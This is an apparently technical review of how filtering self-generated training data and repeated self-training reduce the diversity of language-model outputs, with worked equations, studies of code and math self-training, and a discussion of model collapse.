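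Every chain ended well below its starting accuracy, and none of the filters was consistently best. Self-scoring did best on HumanEval+ for three of the models but was never best on MBPP+, where StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best without a filter. The perplexity filter beat no filtering in only three of the eight rows. The ranking also changed between rounds. After round three, StarCoder2 solved 26.7% of MBPP+ with self-scoring and 21.2% without a filter, but after round five it solved 6.6% with self-scoring and 17.2% without a filter.

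Some of these differences are probably noise. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so SantaCoder's lead with self-scoring over compilation is only four problems. Song and colleagues also tested the compilation filter with some of its decisions reversed at random. The model kept 23% of its starting HumanEval score with no reversals, 4% with 5% of decisions reversed, and 26% with 20% reversed. Chance differences between runs may explain much of this pattern, since it's hard to see why more errors would help. Song and colleagues interpret it as a sign that training is sensitive to errors in the filter.

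In round five, about 90% of the programs selected for Qwen2.5-Coder ran with the compilation filter, compared with 33% with no filter and 32% with self-scoring. The self-scoring filter selected from 20,000 programs, yet its selections ran no more often than the unfiltered model's output. This suggests that the score had stopped reflecting whether code works, although the two chains had different models by then. Comparing the accepted and rejected programs of one model would test this more directly.

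The compilation filter's 90% may also be misleadingly high. In a similar check on SantaCoder, Song and colleagues counted a program as passing if it stopped only because a library was missing. At round ten, only 11% of the programs in the compilation chain finished without an error.

The study includes one filter stack, which combines compilation with the repetition and length rules. Song and colleagues ran it on SantaCoder and plotted the results in an appendix. Accuracy again fell below its starting point, but the stack isn't in the tables, so the benefit of combining the filters is unclear. A graph in the main text labelled "Compile + Quality average" averages the results of the two separate filters, so it doesn't show the stack.

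Making 5% of the training set fresh, verified outside data didn't prevent the decline. The model kept 18% of its starting accuracy, compared with 25% when trained on filtered programs alone.

The main outcomes are accuracy, not diversity. The paper's argument that variety also shrinks is mathematical. It represents each program as a list of numbers, like an embedding, and uses a covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$ to describe how much the programs of round $t$ vary in each direction. It then assumes that every round of training transforms this matrix in the same way:

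$$\Sigma_{t+1} = A\,\Sigma_t A^{\top}$$

In the simplest case, $A$ stretches or shrinks each direction by its own factor $a_i$, so every round multiplies the variance in that direction by $a_i^2$. If two directions start with equal variance and have factors of 1 and 0.8, their variances differ by a factor of 9.3 after five rounds, and most of the remaining variance lies along the first. This is a linear approximation, and real training may change the programs differently in each round. Song and colleagues did not test the prediction by measuring how varied the programs were.

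### When a self-judging filter stops filtering

Song and colleagues also prove that a self-judging filter has no effect if it treats all of the model's outputs alike. Let $p(c \mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes program $c$ for problem $x$, and suppose that the filter accepts every program the model might write for that problem with the same probability $\kappa$. In the reweighting rule, $\kappa$ then comes out of the sum in the denominator. Since the probabilities $p(c' \mid x)$ add up to one, the program's share of the accepted set, $q(c \mid x)$, equals its original probability:

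$$q(c \mid x) = \frac{p(c \mid x)\,\kappa}{\kappa \sum_{c'} p(c' \mid x)} = p(c \mid x)$$

The accepted programs are then a random sample of the model's output, and training on them is equivalent to training with no filter. This is true whether the overall pass rate $\kappa$ is 99% or 10%, so a low pass rate doesn't show that a filter is useful.

The proof allows $\kappa$ to differ between problems, but it assumes that the mix of problems in the training set stays the same. A pipeline that pools all its responses may break this assumption, because the filter then favours problems with a high $\kappa$, as the length limit favoured easy proofs in the earlier example.

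The self-scoring filter in the experiment ranked the programs and discarded three-quarters of them, however high their scores were. The theorem therefore applies to this filter only if the ranking became effectively random. Song and colleagues report that self-scores rose while accuracy fell, but rising scores alone don't show that the ranking became random, because high scores can still differ from one another.

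A model that judges its own responses can narrow the training set in early rounds and stop filtering in later ones. It trains on responses it scored highly, so its next responses will tend to resemble them, and more will pass. Its scoring can also change, because training alters the weights that produce the scores. Suppose that unusual responses start as 20% of the acceptable ones, that the model reproduces the shares it trains on, and that a self-judging threshold filter changes as follows.

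| Round | Conventional responses that pass | Unusual responses that pass | Wrong responses that pass | Unusual share of acceptable survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 45% | 20% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 95% | 76% | 60% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 9.1% |

By round three, the filter no longer removes unusual responses at a higher rate than others, but their share doesn't recover. Nearly every wrong response now enters the training set.

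When a model judges its own responses, a rising pass rate can therefore mean either that the model has learned to meet the standard or that the standard has become meaningless. An auditor can check which by having the current model score the same labelled responses every round, including conventional, unusual and wrong ones. Since these responses never change, any change in their pass rates must come from the judge.

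A judge doesn't have to match a fixed external standard exactly to be useful, but the tolerable error depends on how many responses deserve to pass. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between the judge's acceptance probability and the external standard's for any response, and let $z_0$ be the smallest share of the model's output that the external standard accepts for any prompt. Song and colleagues prove that the two accepted distributions, $q_A$ for the judge and $q_H$ for the external standard, satisfy

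$$\sum_c \left|q_A(c \mid x) - q_H(c \mid x)\right| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{z_0 - \varepsilon}$$

when $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $z_0$. If the judge is never off by more than 5 percentage points and the standard accepts at least half of the output, the limit is 0.22, which means that at most 11% of the probability is in the wrong place. If the standard accepts only 10% of the output, the same judge has a limit of 2. That is the largest difference any two distributions can have, so on hard prompts the formula gives no guarantee at all.

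## What experiments over several rounds have found

Six studies have measured how the variety of a model's responses changes over repeated rounds of self-training. Variety fell steadily in some studies and rose at first in others. Only one study also trained a model without a filter, and that model lost the most variety.

Four of the studies date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced. The two from 2026 tested newer but still small models, and one of these two studies includes the unfiltered comparison.

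### Loss from filtering and loss from self-training

A round can reduce variety at two points. Loss from filtering is the fall in variety between the acceptable responses a model generates and those that pass the filters. Loss from self-training is the fall between the responses that pass and the ones the retrained model generates next. If $G_t$ is the variety of the acceptable responses generated in round $t$, and $K_t$ is the variety of those that pass, then

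$$\frac{G_{t+1}}{G_t} = \frac{K_t}{G_t} \times \frac{G_{t+1}}{K_t}$$

Suppose two acceptable responses to the same prompt use different strategies 50% of the time before filtering, 45% after filtering, and 36% in the next round, after training. The filter preserved 90% of the variety and training preserved 80% of what was left, so 72% remains. A developer who compares only the two rounds might blame the filter for the fall from 50% to 36%, although training caused most of it.

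Fine-tuning can make a model's outputs less diverse even without a filter or generated text. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on human-written solutions to school word problems. After two passes through the data, 96 samples per training problem contained an average of 3.7 different correct solutions, compared with 2.9 after four passes. The share of test problems with at least one correct answer in 96 samples (pass@96) fell from 76% to 72%, although the accuracy of the model's single most likely answer rose from 36% to 41%.

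The six studies report how varied a model's output is from round to round, so their results combine the two losses. Separating the losses requires either measuring diversity before and after the filter in the same round or training a parallel series of models without the filter.

### Experiments that kept correct answers

Wu and colleagues found the clearest decline in diversity. They trained Mistral-7B on human-written solutions in the first round. In each later round, the latest model generated 50 solutions per problem, and they trained it further on the correct ones. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one, and a schedule that alternated the two methods. Over about five rounds, accuracy generally rose and then levelled off. The variety of wording, meaning and equations fell with all three methods, although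 DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning than fine-tuning on correct solutions. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the alternating schedule also lost variety.

The equation measure can detect a loss of variety in solution methods, as one of their test problems shows. A 300-gram bag of chips contains five servings of 250 calories each, and the task is to find how many grams someone can eat with 200 calories left for the day. One method is to calculate that 200 calories is 0.8 of a serving and take 0.8 of the 60 grams in a serving. Another is to divide 200 by the whole bag's 1,250 calories and take 0.16 of 300 grams. Both give 48 grams, and the model's samples include both. If later samples all used the first method, the share of unique equations would fall even if every sentence were worded differently.

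The measured decline in diversity is probably real. Some of it could be an artefact of sample size, because a more accurate model produces more correct solutions to compare. But Wu and colleagues found that variety also fell among incorrect solutions, which became fewer as accuracy rose. Their measure of variety in meaning also avoids this bias, because it averages over pairs of solutions.

Most of the narrowing among correct solutions to a problem probably came from training rather than the filter, because a near-perfect answer check barely changes the mix of correct solutions. The study did not include a model trained without the filter, so it cannot confirm this.

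Wu and colleagues also looked at problems that a later model solved but the first-round model got wrong when it gave its most likely response. When the first-round model got up to 64 attempts at these problems, it solved nearly all of them. The later rounds mostly made existing solutions more likely rather than teaching the model to solve new problems.

Havrilla and colleagues also kept correct answers, but variety rose for two rounds and then levelled off. In the version of their experiment without human-written solutions, Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters started from a prompt containing two worked examples. In each of up to five rounds, the models wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers removed wrong and duplicate solutions, added the rest to those from earlier rounds, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the combined set.

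Two solutions counted as different in text if their wording differed, and as different in calculation if their sequence of calculations differed. Both kinds of variety rose over the first two rounds. After that, the variety of calculations stayed flat or fell slightly, while the larger model's text kept becoming more varied until almost every sample was a new string of words. An auditor who compared only the text would have missed that the model had stopped producing new ways to calculate the answer.

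The early rise may partly reflect how weak the models were at the start, because a model that produces more correct solutions has more room for different ones. On the school word problems, the larger model's accuracy rose from 3% to 40%, and its pass@96 from 27% to 83%.

Removing duplicates probably helped as well. Suppose a model writes 50 correct solutions to a problem, 40 of them identical and the other ten all different. Removing the duplicates reduces the common solution's share of the training examples for that problem from 80% to 9% (one in 11). This counteracts self-training's tendency to reinforce whatever the model already writes most often.

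In the ReST-EM experiments, Singh and colleagues trained PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, for up to three rounds on competition mathematics and introductory programming, filtering its solutions with an answer check or software tests. The trained model solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts tested (pass@k), but its lead was usually largest with a single attempt and shrank somewhat with more. That fits Wu and colleagues' finding that self-training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

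### When the model checks its own answers

An answer check keeps a correct solution however rare it is, but a model that judges its own work may reject it. In *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a seven-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model wrote solutions to school word problems, reasoned about whether each was correct, and then trained on the ones it accepted. Over several rounds, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. The same pattern appeared on competition mathematics.

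Both changes can happen at once if the model improves on problems it can already solve and gets worse on the rest. The following example uses invented success rates for 100 problems.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on 80 easier problems | 50% | 80% |
| Success rate on 20 harder problems | 5% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 41% | 64% |
| Average pass@64 | 99% | 81% |

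The trained model is better for someone who wants one answer but worse for someone who can check 64 answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model failed to identify rare correct answers and converged on wrong ones.

The reweighting rule shows how that could happen. Suppose 5% of a model's solutions to a hard problem are correct but use an unfamiliar method. The model accepts 40% of these and 60% of the wrong solutions, which look more conventional. Correct solutions then make up 3.4% of the training examples for that problem. If the acceptance rates stay the same, the share falls to 0.7% after five rounds. Filtering with an answer key would have kept only the correct solutions from the first round.

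The filter also stopped being useful after two or three rounds, when the solutions it accepted from models with 7 to 72 billion parameters were hardly more accurate than the full set. When the researchers replaced the 7-billion-parameter model's written verdicts with a ranking by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", the filter stopped being useful after one round. The ranking tended to make accuracy on individual questions very high or very low, while the written verdicts raised it slightly on most questions.

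### Selecting from only five templates

Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, measured the variety of instructions rather than answers. Their model, Qwen3-8B, had to learn facts from short passages by training on text it wrote about them. In each round, it wrote five templates, each containing training settings and an instruction for turning any passage into training text, such as by listing the passage's implications. The model applied each template three times to each of 50 passages. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each resulting text, then tested the copy with questions about the passage without showing it the passage.

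For each passage, the researchers first discarded any template that had not improved the copies' accuracy. Of the rest, they kept the two with the highest average accuracy, and the best text written from each. This is a threshold filter followed by a ranking filter. They then trained the model on the selected templates and texts, and the updated model wrote the next five templates.

The average text similarity among the five templates rose from 0.79 at the start to about 0.92 after two rounds, and stayed there for the next two. The templates converged on asking for metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes, even though the researchers kept two templates per passage to preserve variety and generated some with extra randomness. The narrowing brought little benefit, since accuracy on new passages rose only from 26.3% to 28.7%.

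Cheong and colleagues suggest that a few slightly better templates were selected for many passages and so dominated the training set. The set could contain up to 100 template examples, two for each passage, but at most five different templates. If all 100 places were filled, each template would appear at least 20 times on average.

With so few templates, sampling drift alone could cause much of the convergence. Suppose each new set of five consisted of random copies from the previous five. Any two templates in the new set would have a 20% chance of being copies of the same one. After four rounds, the chance that two templates descended from different originals would be only $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$. A real model also writes new variations, so this is only a rough guide. Repeating the rounds with randomly selected templates would show how much the ranking contributed to the convergence.

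Similarity rose further, from 0.81 to 0.98, in a version where the prompt included the two best and two worst templates so far. The two best were examples the researchers had supplied at the start, and no later template beat them. The prompt therefore included the same two successful examples in every round, and the model's templates came to resemble a mixture of them. Some of this convergence came from the prompt rather than from training on selected data.

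### A comparison with no filter

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) reports the most useful experiment for isolating the filter's effect. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a four-billion-parameter reasoning model, wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 school word problems. Zhang chose training examples by several rules, trained a separate series of models with each rule, and repeated the cycle for five rounds, each starting from the previous round's model.

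The strictest rule was a filter stack. A solution had to reach the correct answer and pass three checks of its reasoning:

- **Arithmetic:** At least 80% of the equations that a program could read had to be correct.
- **Consistency:** A named quantity could not change by more than half between steps that were far apart.
- **Constraints:** Counts of people or objects had to be whole numbers and could not be negative.

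The table shows the results, with a higher Self-BLEU meaning less variety. Accuracy started at 80.5%.

| Solutions kept | Number kept in round 1 | Self-BLEU, round 1 | Self-BLEU, round 5 | Accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 7,473 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 73.2% |
| All with the correct answer | 46,836 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 85.8% |
| All with the model's most common answer | 47,561 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 85.1% |
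| All with the correct answer and verified reasoning | 30,983 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 91.0% |

Without a filter, Self-BLEU doubled. With an answer check, it rose about a third as much, and with verified reasoning it rose by only 0.05. Adding DPO to the verified series made little difference, and Self-BLEU ended at 0.34.

The comparison has a serious flaw because the unfiltered series trained on far fewer solutions. It had at most one solution per problem in each round, while the answer check left an average of about six. Training on only one solution per problem might make a model's solutions less varied even if the filter had no effect. Zhang could have tested this by training the unfiltered series on 46,836 randomly chosen solutions.

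Sample size doesn't explain the whole pattern, however. In round one, the verified series trained on a third fewer solutions than the answer-check series, yet its Self-BLEU rose less. Fewer training steps would normally change a model less, but the unfiltered model changed most despite having only about 470 steps in round one, compared with about 2,900 for the answer-check model.

The verified model's diversity looked well preserved by Self-BLEU, but that measure doesn't show whether the filters preserved every style. In round one, 21.7% of correct solutions contained no equation that the program could read, for instance because they wrote "five times three" in words. These solutions passed the arithmetic check automatically, so that check alone would have raised their share to about 26%. By round five, their share of the verified model's correct solutions had fallen by nearly half, to 11.6%,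 compared with 20.9% for the answer-check model. The other two checks may have rejected them more often, or training may have favoured explicit equations for some other reason.

The reasoning checks can also reject valid approaches. A correct solution could fail the whole-number rule for using an average of 2.5 children per family, or fail the consistency check for using "total" to mean 10 apples and, four steps later, 30 pieces of fruit. In a manual audit of 100 rejected solutions with correct answers, Zhang estimated false rejections at 1.8% to 3.5%, depending on the series. This rate is low overall, but the audit doesn't show whether the errors mostly affected a few strategies.

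### How a filter can preserve variety

A filter can only remove responses from a round, but the next model's variety also depends on what it learns from the remaining responses. If the rejected responses would have made the model more repetitive, removing them can preserve more variety in later rounds than the filter removed at the start.

Suppose self-training without a filter removes 15% of a model's variety each round. Suppose also that a threshold filter removes 20% once, by rejecting an acceptable style, but reduces the loss from self-training to 5% a round by rejecting faulty responses.

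| Variety after round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 85 | 72 | 61 | 52 | 44 |
| Filter | 76 | 72 | 69 | 65 | 62 |

The filtered model is less varied than the unfiltered model after one round, about equally varied after two, and much more varied after five. Researchers who stopped after round one would conclude that the filter reduces variety. Despite the later gain, the filter would still have removed an acceptable style. A better filter that removed only faulty responses would leave 77 after five rounds.

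Repetitive text is a likely cause of the extra loss. If a model occasionally gets stuck repeating a phrase, training it on its own unfiltered output makes it do so more often, as may have happened in Mitchell's unfiltered series. In Zhang's experiment, the unfiltered training set could include solutions that reached the limit of 1,536 tokens without giving an answer, but the sets that required a correct answer could not. Zhang did not report how often solutions reached the limit without an answer.

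Zhang's explanation is that reasoning mistakes accumulate. The round-five results support this for arithmetic. The arithmetic check would have rejected 21.2% of correct solutions from the unfiltered model, 15.3% from the answer-check model and 9.1% from the verified model, compared with about 16% in round one. Better arithmetic doesn't by itself make solutions more varied, so the link between these errors and Self-BLEU remains a hypothesis.

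Mitchell's entropy filter gives separate evidence that a filter can help, because every series in that experiment trained on the same number of documents. But the filter selected directly for variety, unlike an answer check.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Model and task | Filter | Rounds | Measure of variety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, 2023 | PaLM 2-L, mathematics and programming | Correct answer or passing tests, at most 10 solutions per problem | Up to 3 | Pass@k | Higher than the original model at every k tested |
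| Havrilla and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 2 7B and 13B, school word problems | Correct answer, duplicates removed | Up to 5 | Different texts and calculations | Both rose for two rounds, then calculations levelled off or fell |
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | Mistral-7B, mathematics and other problem-solving | Correct answer | About 5 | Wording, meaning and equations | All fell |
| Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Qwen-1.5 7B, school word problems | The model's own verdict | Several, with little gain after 2 or 3 | Pass@k | Rose at small k, fell at large k |
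| Cheong and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-8B, templates for learning from passages | Improved accuracy, then the best two per passage | 4 | Text similarity among five templates | Rose from 0.79 to about 0.92 |
| Zhang, 2026 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, school word problems | None, correct answer, most common answer, or verified reasoning | 5 | Self-BLEU | Rose from 0.32 to 0.64 with no filter, to about 0.40 with an answer check or vote, and to 0.35 with verified reasoning |

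Some of the disagreement arises because the studies use different measures. Pass@k can rise because a model solves more problems, even if its solutions to each one become more alike. The increase that Singh and colleagues found is therefore compatible with the decline that Wu and colleagues found. Havrilla and colleagues got different results for the same model depending on whether they compared its text or its calculations.

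The two studies that used pass@k probably got different results at large k because their filters differed in accuracy. Singh and colleagues used answer keys and software tests, which can keep a rare correct solution that a model would reject. But the studies also used different models and tasks, so this is not a controlled comparison. In Zhang's experiment, keeping the most common answer preserved as much variety as checking answers against a key. The model was already right about 80% of the time, so its most common answer was usually correct. On harder problems, the same rule could discard every correct solution.

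Variety can rise in the first few rounds and then fall, so an experiment that ends early can miss the decline. Havrilla and colleagues would have reported only an increase if they had stopped after two rounds. Singh and colleagues ran at most three rounds, and accuracy on programming problems had already begun to fall in the second. Their results don't show how pass@k would have changed by round five.

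Restarting from the original model may also protect variety. Singh and colleagues restarted every round, as did Havrilla and colleagues, and neither team found a steady decline. The Wu, Cheong and Zhang experiments continued from the latest model, and variety fell in all three. Restarting limits how long any one model trains on similar examples. Wu and colleagues made three passes through the data in each round of supervised fine-tuning, so five rounds amount to 15 passes. Havrilla and colleagues returned to the pretrained model each round, so each of their models had only four passes.

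These experiments differ in too many other ways to show that restarting was the cause. Havrilla and colleagues also removed duplicates and kept data from earlier rounds, and Singh and colleagues limited the number of solutions per problem. They also tested restarting directly on a smaller PaLM 2 model. It made little difference on the programming problems used for training, but accuracy on a separate programming test was much higher with restarts. They didn't report how it affected variety.

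### What changes when a pipeline adds filters

None of the six studies measured variety while changing the number of filters and keeping the number of training samples fixed. Zhang came closest by comparing one answer check with a stack of four checks, but the stack left a third fewer solutions. Those solutions had a lower Self-BLEU, which means they were more varied by that measure.

The three reasoning checks mostly rejected different solutions. Separately, they passed 84.1%, 87.2% and 91.8% of the solutions with correct answers. Together they passed 66.3%, close to the 67.3% expected if the checks were independent. The stack therefore removed about a third of these solutions, although the strictest check alone removed only 16%. Many of the rejected solutions contained real errors, so these figures don't measure the loss of acceptable solutions.

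Song, Zhang and colleagues also tested stacked filters, keeping only solutions that passed two or three of the model's own judging methods. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, the best single method raised the accuracy of the selected solutions by 4.7 percentage points, and all three together raised it by 5.5. The methods' scores were generally weakly correlated, which helps a stack catch more errors but can also make it discard more unusual correct solutions. The researchers measured accuracy in a single round, so their results don't show how much variety the stack removed.

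Two studies outside these six held the sample size fixed. Mitchell did not test stacked filters, and Song, Cai and Zhao tested them but did not measure diversity.

Wu and colleagues' models lost variety with a single answer check, and Zhang's lost the most with no filter, so neither loss is evidence against stacking filters. The prediction that a stack of filters removes more variety than one filter therefore rests on the calculation from pass rates, not on an experiment over several rounds.

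A direct test would train separate series of models with no filter, one filter and several filters, on the same number of solutions per problem. The series with stricter filtering would have to generate more candidates to reach that number. At the pass rates in Zhang's first round, the four-check stack would require about 1.5 times as many candidates overall as the answer check alone, and probably far more on hard problems.

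## How the loss relates to model collapse

Model collapse is the progressive loss of rare content, and eventually of quality, when developers repeatedly train models on generated data. It can happen without a filter, as in Zhang's experiment, where the unfiltered series lost both variety and accuracy. A style can disappear through selection, when the filters reject it more often than others, or through sampling drift, when it is lost by chance because each round trains on a finite sample that may contain few or no examples of it.

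### Losing a style by chance

Suppose the filters pass every style equally often, and each new model exactly reproduces the share of each style in its training set. Let $V_t$ be the chance that two random responses from the model in round $t$ have different styles, and let $N$ be the number of independent responses that pass the filters.

Now draw two responses from the next model. Since this model copies its training set, each response has the style of a randomly chosen training example. With probability $1/N$, both responses come from the same example and must match. Otherwise they come from two different examples, which the previous model generated independently, so they differ with probability $V_t$. On average, then,

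$$V_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) V_t$$

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) give the same law in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They limit it to pure resampling and don't claim that it describes neural network training in general.

The last row of the table uses the 5.3% share that the four-filter stack left to the rare style.

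| | 10 survivors per round | 40 survivors per round |
|---|---|---|
| Average variety left after one round | 90% | 97.5% |
| Average variety left after five rounds | 59% | 88% |
| Chance that a style with a 5.3% share has no survivor in a round | 58% | 11% |

A model that only copies its training set can't bring back a style missing from it. Drift doesn't favour any style. With ten survivors, the rare style disappears in 58% of runs and averages 12.6% in the others, so its average over all runs stays at 5.3%. Selection lowers the share in most runs. A developer can tell drift from selection by repeating a round with different random samples. If the same style declines nearly every time, the cause is probably selection.

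Drift matters more when the model applies what it learns to fewer prompts. A layout habit carries over across prompts, so $N$ is close to the size of the whole training set. With the 77,402 survivors of the four-filter example, chance typically moves a 5.3% share by less than 0.1 percentage points. For a proof method that suits only one problem, $N$ is just the small number of correct solutions to that problem. With 40 solutions, chance typically moves the same 5.3% share by 3.5 points, and with ten, by 7.1 points.

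Stricter stacks speed up drift because they leave fewer solutions to train on. If a model writes 50 solutions to a problem, a stack that passes 80% leaves 40, and one that passes 20% leaves 10. The developer can still get 40 from the stricter stack by sampling 200 solutions. This slows drift to the rate under the looser stack, but the stricter stack still passes some styles more often than others.

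### Replacing the data or adding to it

The founding results on model collapse concern training without a quality filter. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues studied models trained on their predecessors' output. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, restate the mathematical result for a normal distribution repeatedly fitted to its own samples. If each round's samples replace the previous data, the variance shrinks to zero and the tails, which hold the rare content, are lost. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, note that the language models in the *Nature* study repeated phrases within ten rounds. They also list a source of error missing from the drift formula: a model may be unable to represent its training distribution exactly.

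Also in 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors stay bounded when developers keep the original data and add each round's output to it. The same calculation as before shows why. Suppose the original set has $N$ examples and every round adds $N$ more. In round $t$, the new examples make up only $1/(t+1)$ of the pool, so drift removes a fraction $1/(N(t+1)^2)$ of the variety instead of $1/N$.

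| Average variety left after five rounds | 10 new examples per round | 40 new examples per round |
|---|---|---|
| New examples replace the old | 59% | 88% |
| New examples join the old | 95% | 99% |

These losses shrink so quickly that their total stays small no matter how many rounds follow. A formula by Kazdan and colleagues, which Qiao and colleagues reproduce, gives a similar result for the normal distribution. With ten samples per round, the expected variance levels off at 84% of its starting value.

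Mixing in outside data can also stop the decline, even if its share shrinks over time. Zenil and colleagues consider a model whose distribution moves part of the way towards a fixed reference distribution every round. If the reference data make up 1/2 of the first update, 1/3 of the second, 1/4 of the third and so on, the original difference from the reference eventually disappears. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the difference remains forever. This calculation ignores sampling noise. To remove the noise as well, the number of samples per round has to grow faster than the reference share shrinks.

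Keeping all earlier data doesn't stop selection from reducing diversity. Qiao and colleagues study organisations, such as hospitals and banks, that can check generated data only against their own limited records. In their model, each round generates samples, keeps a fixed share of them that are closest to a local target, and adds these to all earlier data. The average moves to the target and the variance still falls to zero, at least as fast as $t^{-\psi}$, where $t$ is the round number and $\psi$ is a positive number that depends on the filter. If $\psi$ is 0.5, the variance falls at least tenfold between round 10 and round 1,000.

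When data accumulates across rounds, drift removes a fraction of the diversity proportional to $1/t^2$ in round $t$, and these fractions have a finite sum. A filter that pulls towards the same target every round removes a fraction proportional to $1/t$, and the sum of these fractions grows without limit. The proof assumes normally distributed data and a ranking filter with a single ideal response, so it doesn't cover a fixed standard that many different responses can meet. The argument applies loosely to a pipeline that ranks responses by their similarity to a small set of approved examples, since any good style missing from that set will score badly.

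### Higher quality with less variety

Model collapse usually suggests that quality falls, but a filtered loop can lose variety while its responses improve. In the loop that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, a user repeatedly picks one of $K$ samples and the next model trains on the picks. They prove a minimum improvement for each round, where $r$ is a sample's reward and $r_*$ is the highest reward available:

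$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}] \ge \mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Suppose $e^r$ is 1 for half of the samples and 2 for the other half, and the user picks from four. Initially, $e^r$ has an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so by the formula its average will rise to at least 1.59. The exact result is 1.63.

The improvement depends on differences in reward between samples, which repeated selection eventually removes. The average reward reaches its maximum and the variance of the reward falls to zero. All samples are then equally good, so the user has no reason to prefer one over another.

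Ferbach and colleagues also connect the loop to preference training, which usually raises the reward while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. When users choose from many samples, $t$ rounds of the loop give the same model as preference training with a penalty weight of $1/t$. Five rounds instead of one therefore have the same effect as cutting the penalty weight to a fifth. If every round also includes data from a fixed reference model, the loop still raises the average reward above the reference model's, but the trained model stays within a bounded distance of the reference.

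Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, reach a conclusion that sounds more optimistic. They find that checking generated data can prevent collapse, even if the checker makes mistakes. Their theory covers questions with two possible answers. The generator is wrong with probability $p$, and the checker keeps a share $\phi$ of correct answers and a share $\psi$ of wrong ones (a different $\psi$ from the one above). With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the survivors becomes perfectly accurate if

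$$p < \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

Correct answers outnumber wrong ones after checking only if the generator's error rate is below a certain limit. For example, if the checker keeps 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, the limit is 67%. If the generator is wrong 60% of the time, 32 correct and 24 wrong answers remain out of every 100, so the errors average out and training succeeds. If it is wrong 70% of the time, 24 correct and 28 wrong answers remain, and the classifier learns to give the wrong answer every time. Real training sets are finite, so the change from success to failure would be less abrupt.

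Feng and colleagues also trained a small transformer to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices and examined its top 50 answers to each problem. The best answer was within 1% of the truth 60.4% of the time, but the answer with the lowest perplexity was that close only 19.2% of the time. The model could produce good answers, but perplexity didn't reliably identify them, so a separate checker could help considerably. In a second experiment, Llama-2 trained on its own unselected news summaries did worse than the model that generated them, but training on selected summaries could produce a better model. Llama-3, though a stronger model, selected Llama-2's summaries less well than Llama-2 did.

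These findings are compatible with those of Ferbach and colleagues because the two papers measure different things. Feng and colleagues supply the questions and measure how well the model answers them. Suppose a model solves the odd-number problem by four methods and is right half the time. After training, it always pairs the ends and is always right. By their measure, training prevented collapse, even though the model lost three of its four methods. *Beyond Model Collapse* uses "collapse" to mean a fall in performance, while Qiao and colleagues use it to mean shrinking variance, and a pipeline can avoid one and still have the other.

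Checking for correctness doesn't force the three strategies to disappear, because in Ferbach's loop, solutions that tie for the highest reward keep their relative shares.

### When correct solutions compete

A theory from 2026 predicts that correct solutions can crowd one another out even when all of them pass. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, model training as a continuous change in the probabilities of complete solutions. Let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the probabilities of two correct solutions to a problem, and let $\rho$ be the total probability of all correct ones. For STaR, which trains a model on its own correct reasoning, they derive

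$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_a}{p_b} = \frac{p_a - p_b}{\rho}$$

If $a$ starts out more common than $b$, the right-hand side is positive and the gap widens. A wider gap makes the right-hand side larger, so the gap grows faster until one solution has almost all the probability.

Under exact reweighting, a perfect correctness filter preserves the ratio between correct solutions. If a problem has two correct solutions and 60% of the correct responses use one of them, the split stays at 60/40 in every round. Under the STaR equation, with the step size of 0.15 that Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use in their simulations, the same split passes 90/10 after about 26 updates and 99/1 after about 44.

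The two calculations differ in how they treat training on the survivors. Reweighting assumes that the new model matches their proportions, whereas in the STaR equation each update raises a solution's log-probability in proportion to how often that solution appears among the correct samples. A more common solution therefore gets a larger increase and makes up even more of the next batch.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls between these extremes. Its pull on a solution weakens as the model's probability for that solution approaches the share in the training set, and stops when they match. In a simplified model with one adjustable score per solution, and a fresh sample for every update, including this effect multiplies the rate by the share of wrong responses:

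$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_a}{p_b} = \frac{p_a - p_b}{\rho}\,(1 - \rho)$$

The common solution still gains, but half as fast when half of the responses are correct, and very slowly when nearly all are correct. So the prediction of rapid concentration depends heavily on how the theory represents a training step.

The evidence comes from simulation. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar used a table of 12 possible solutions, eight of them correct, in place of a language model. STaR settled on one solution almost immediately. A second simulation applied the usual fine-tuning update to sampled solutions and gave nearly the same result. But that simulation trained on only one correct solution at a time, so drift could account for much of the collapse.

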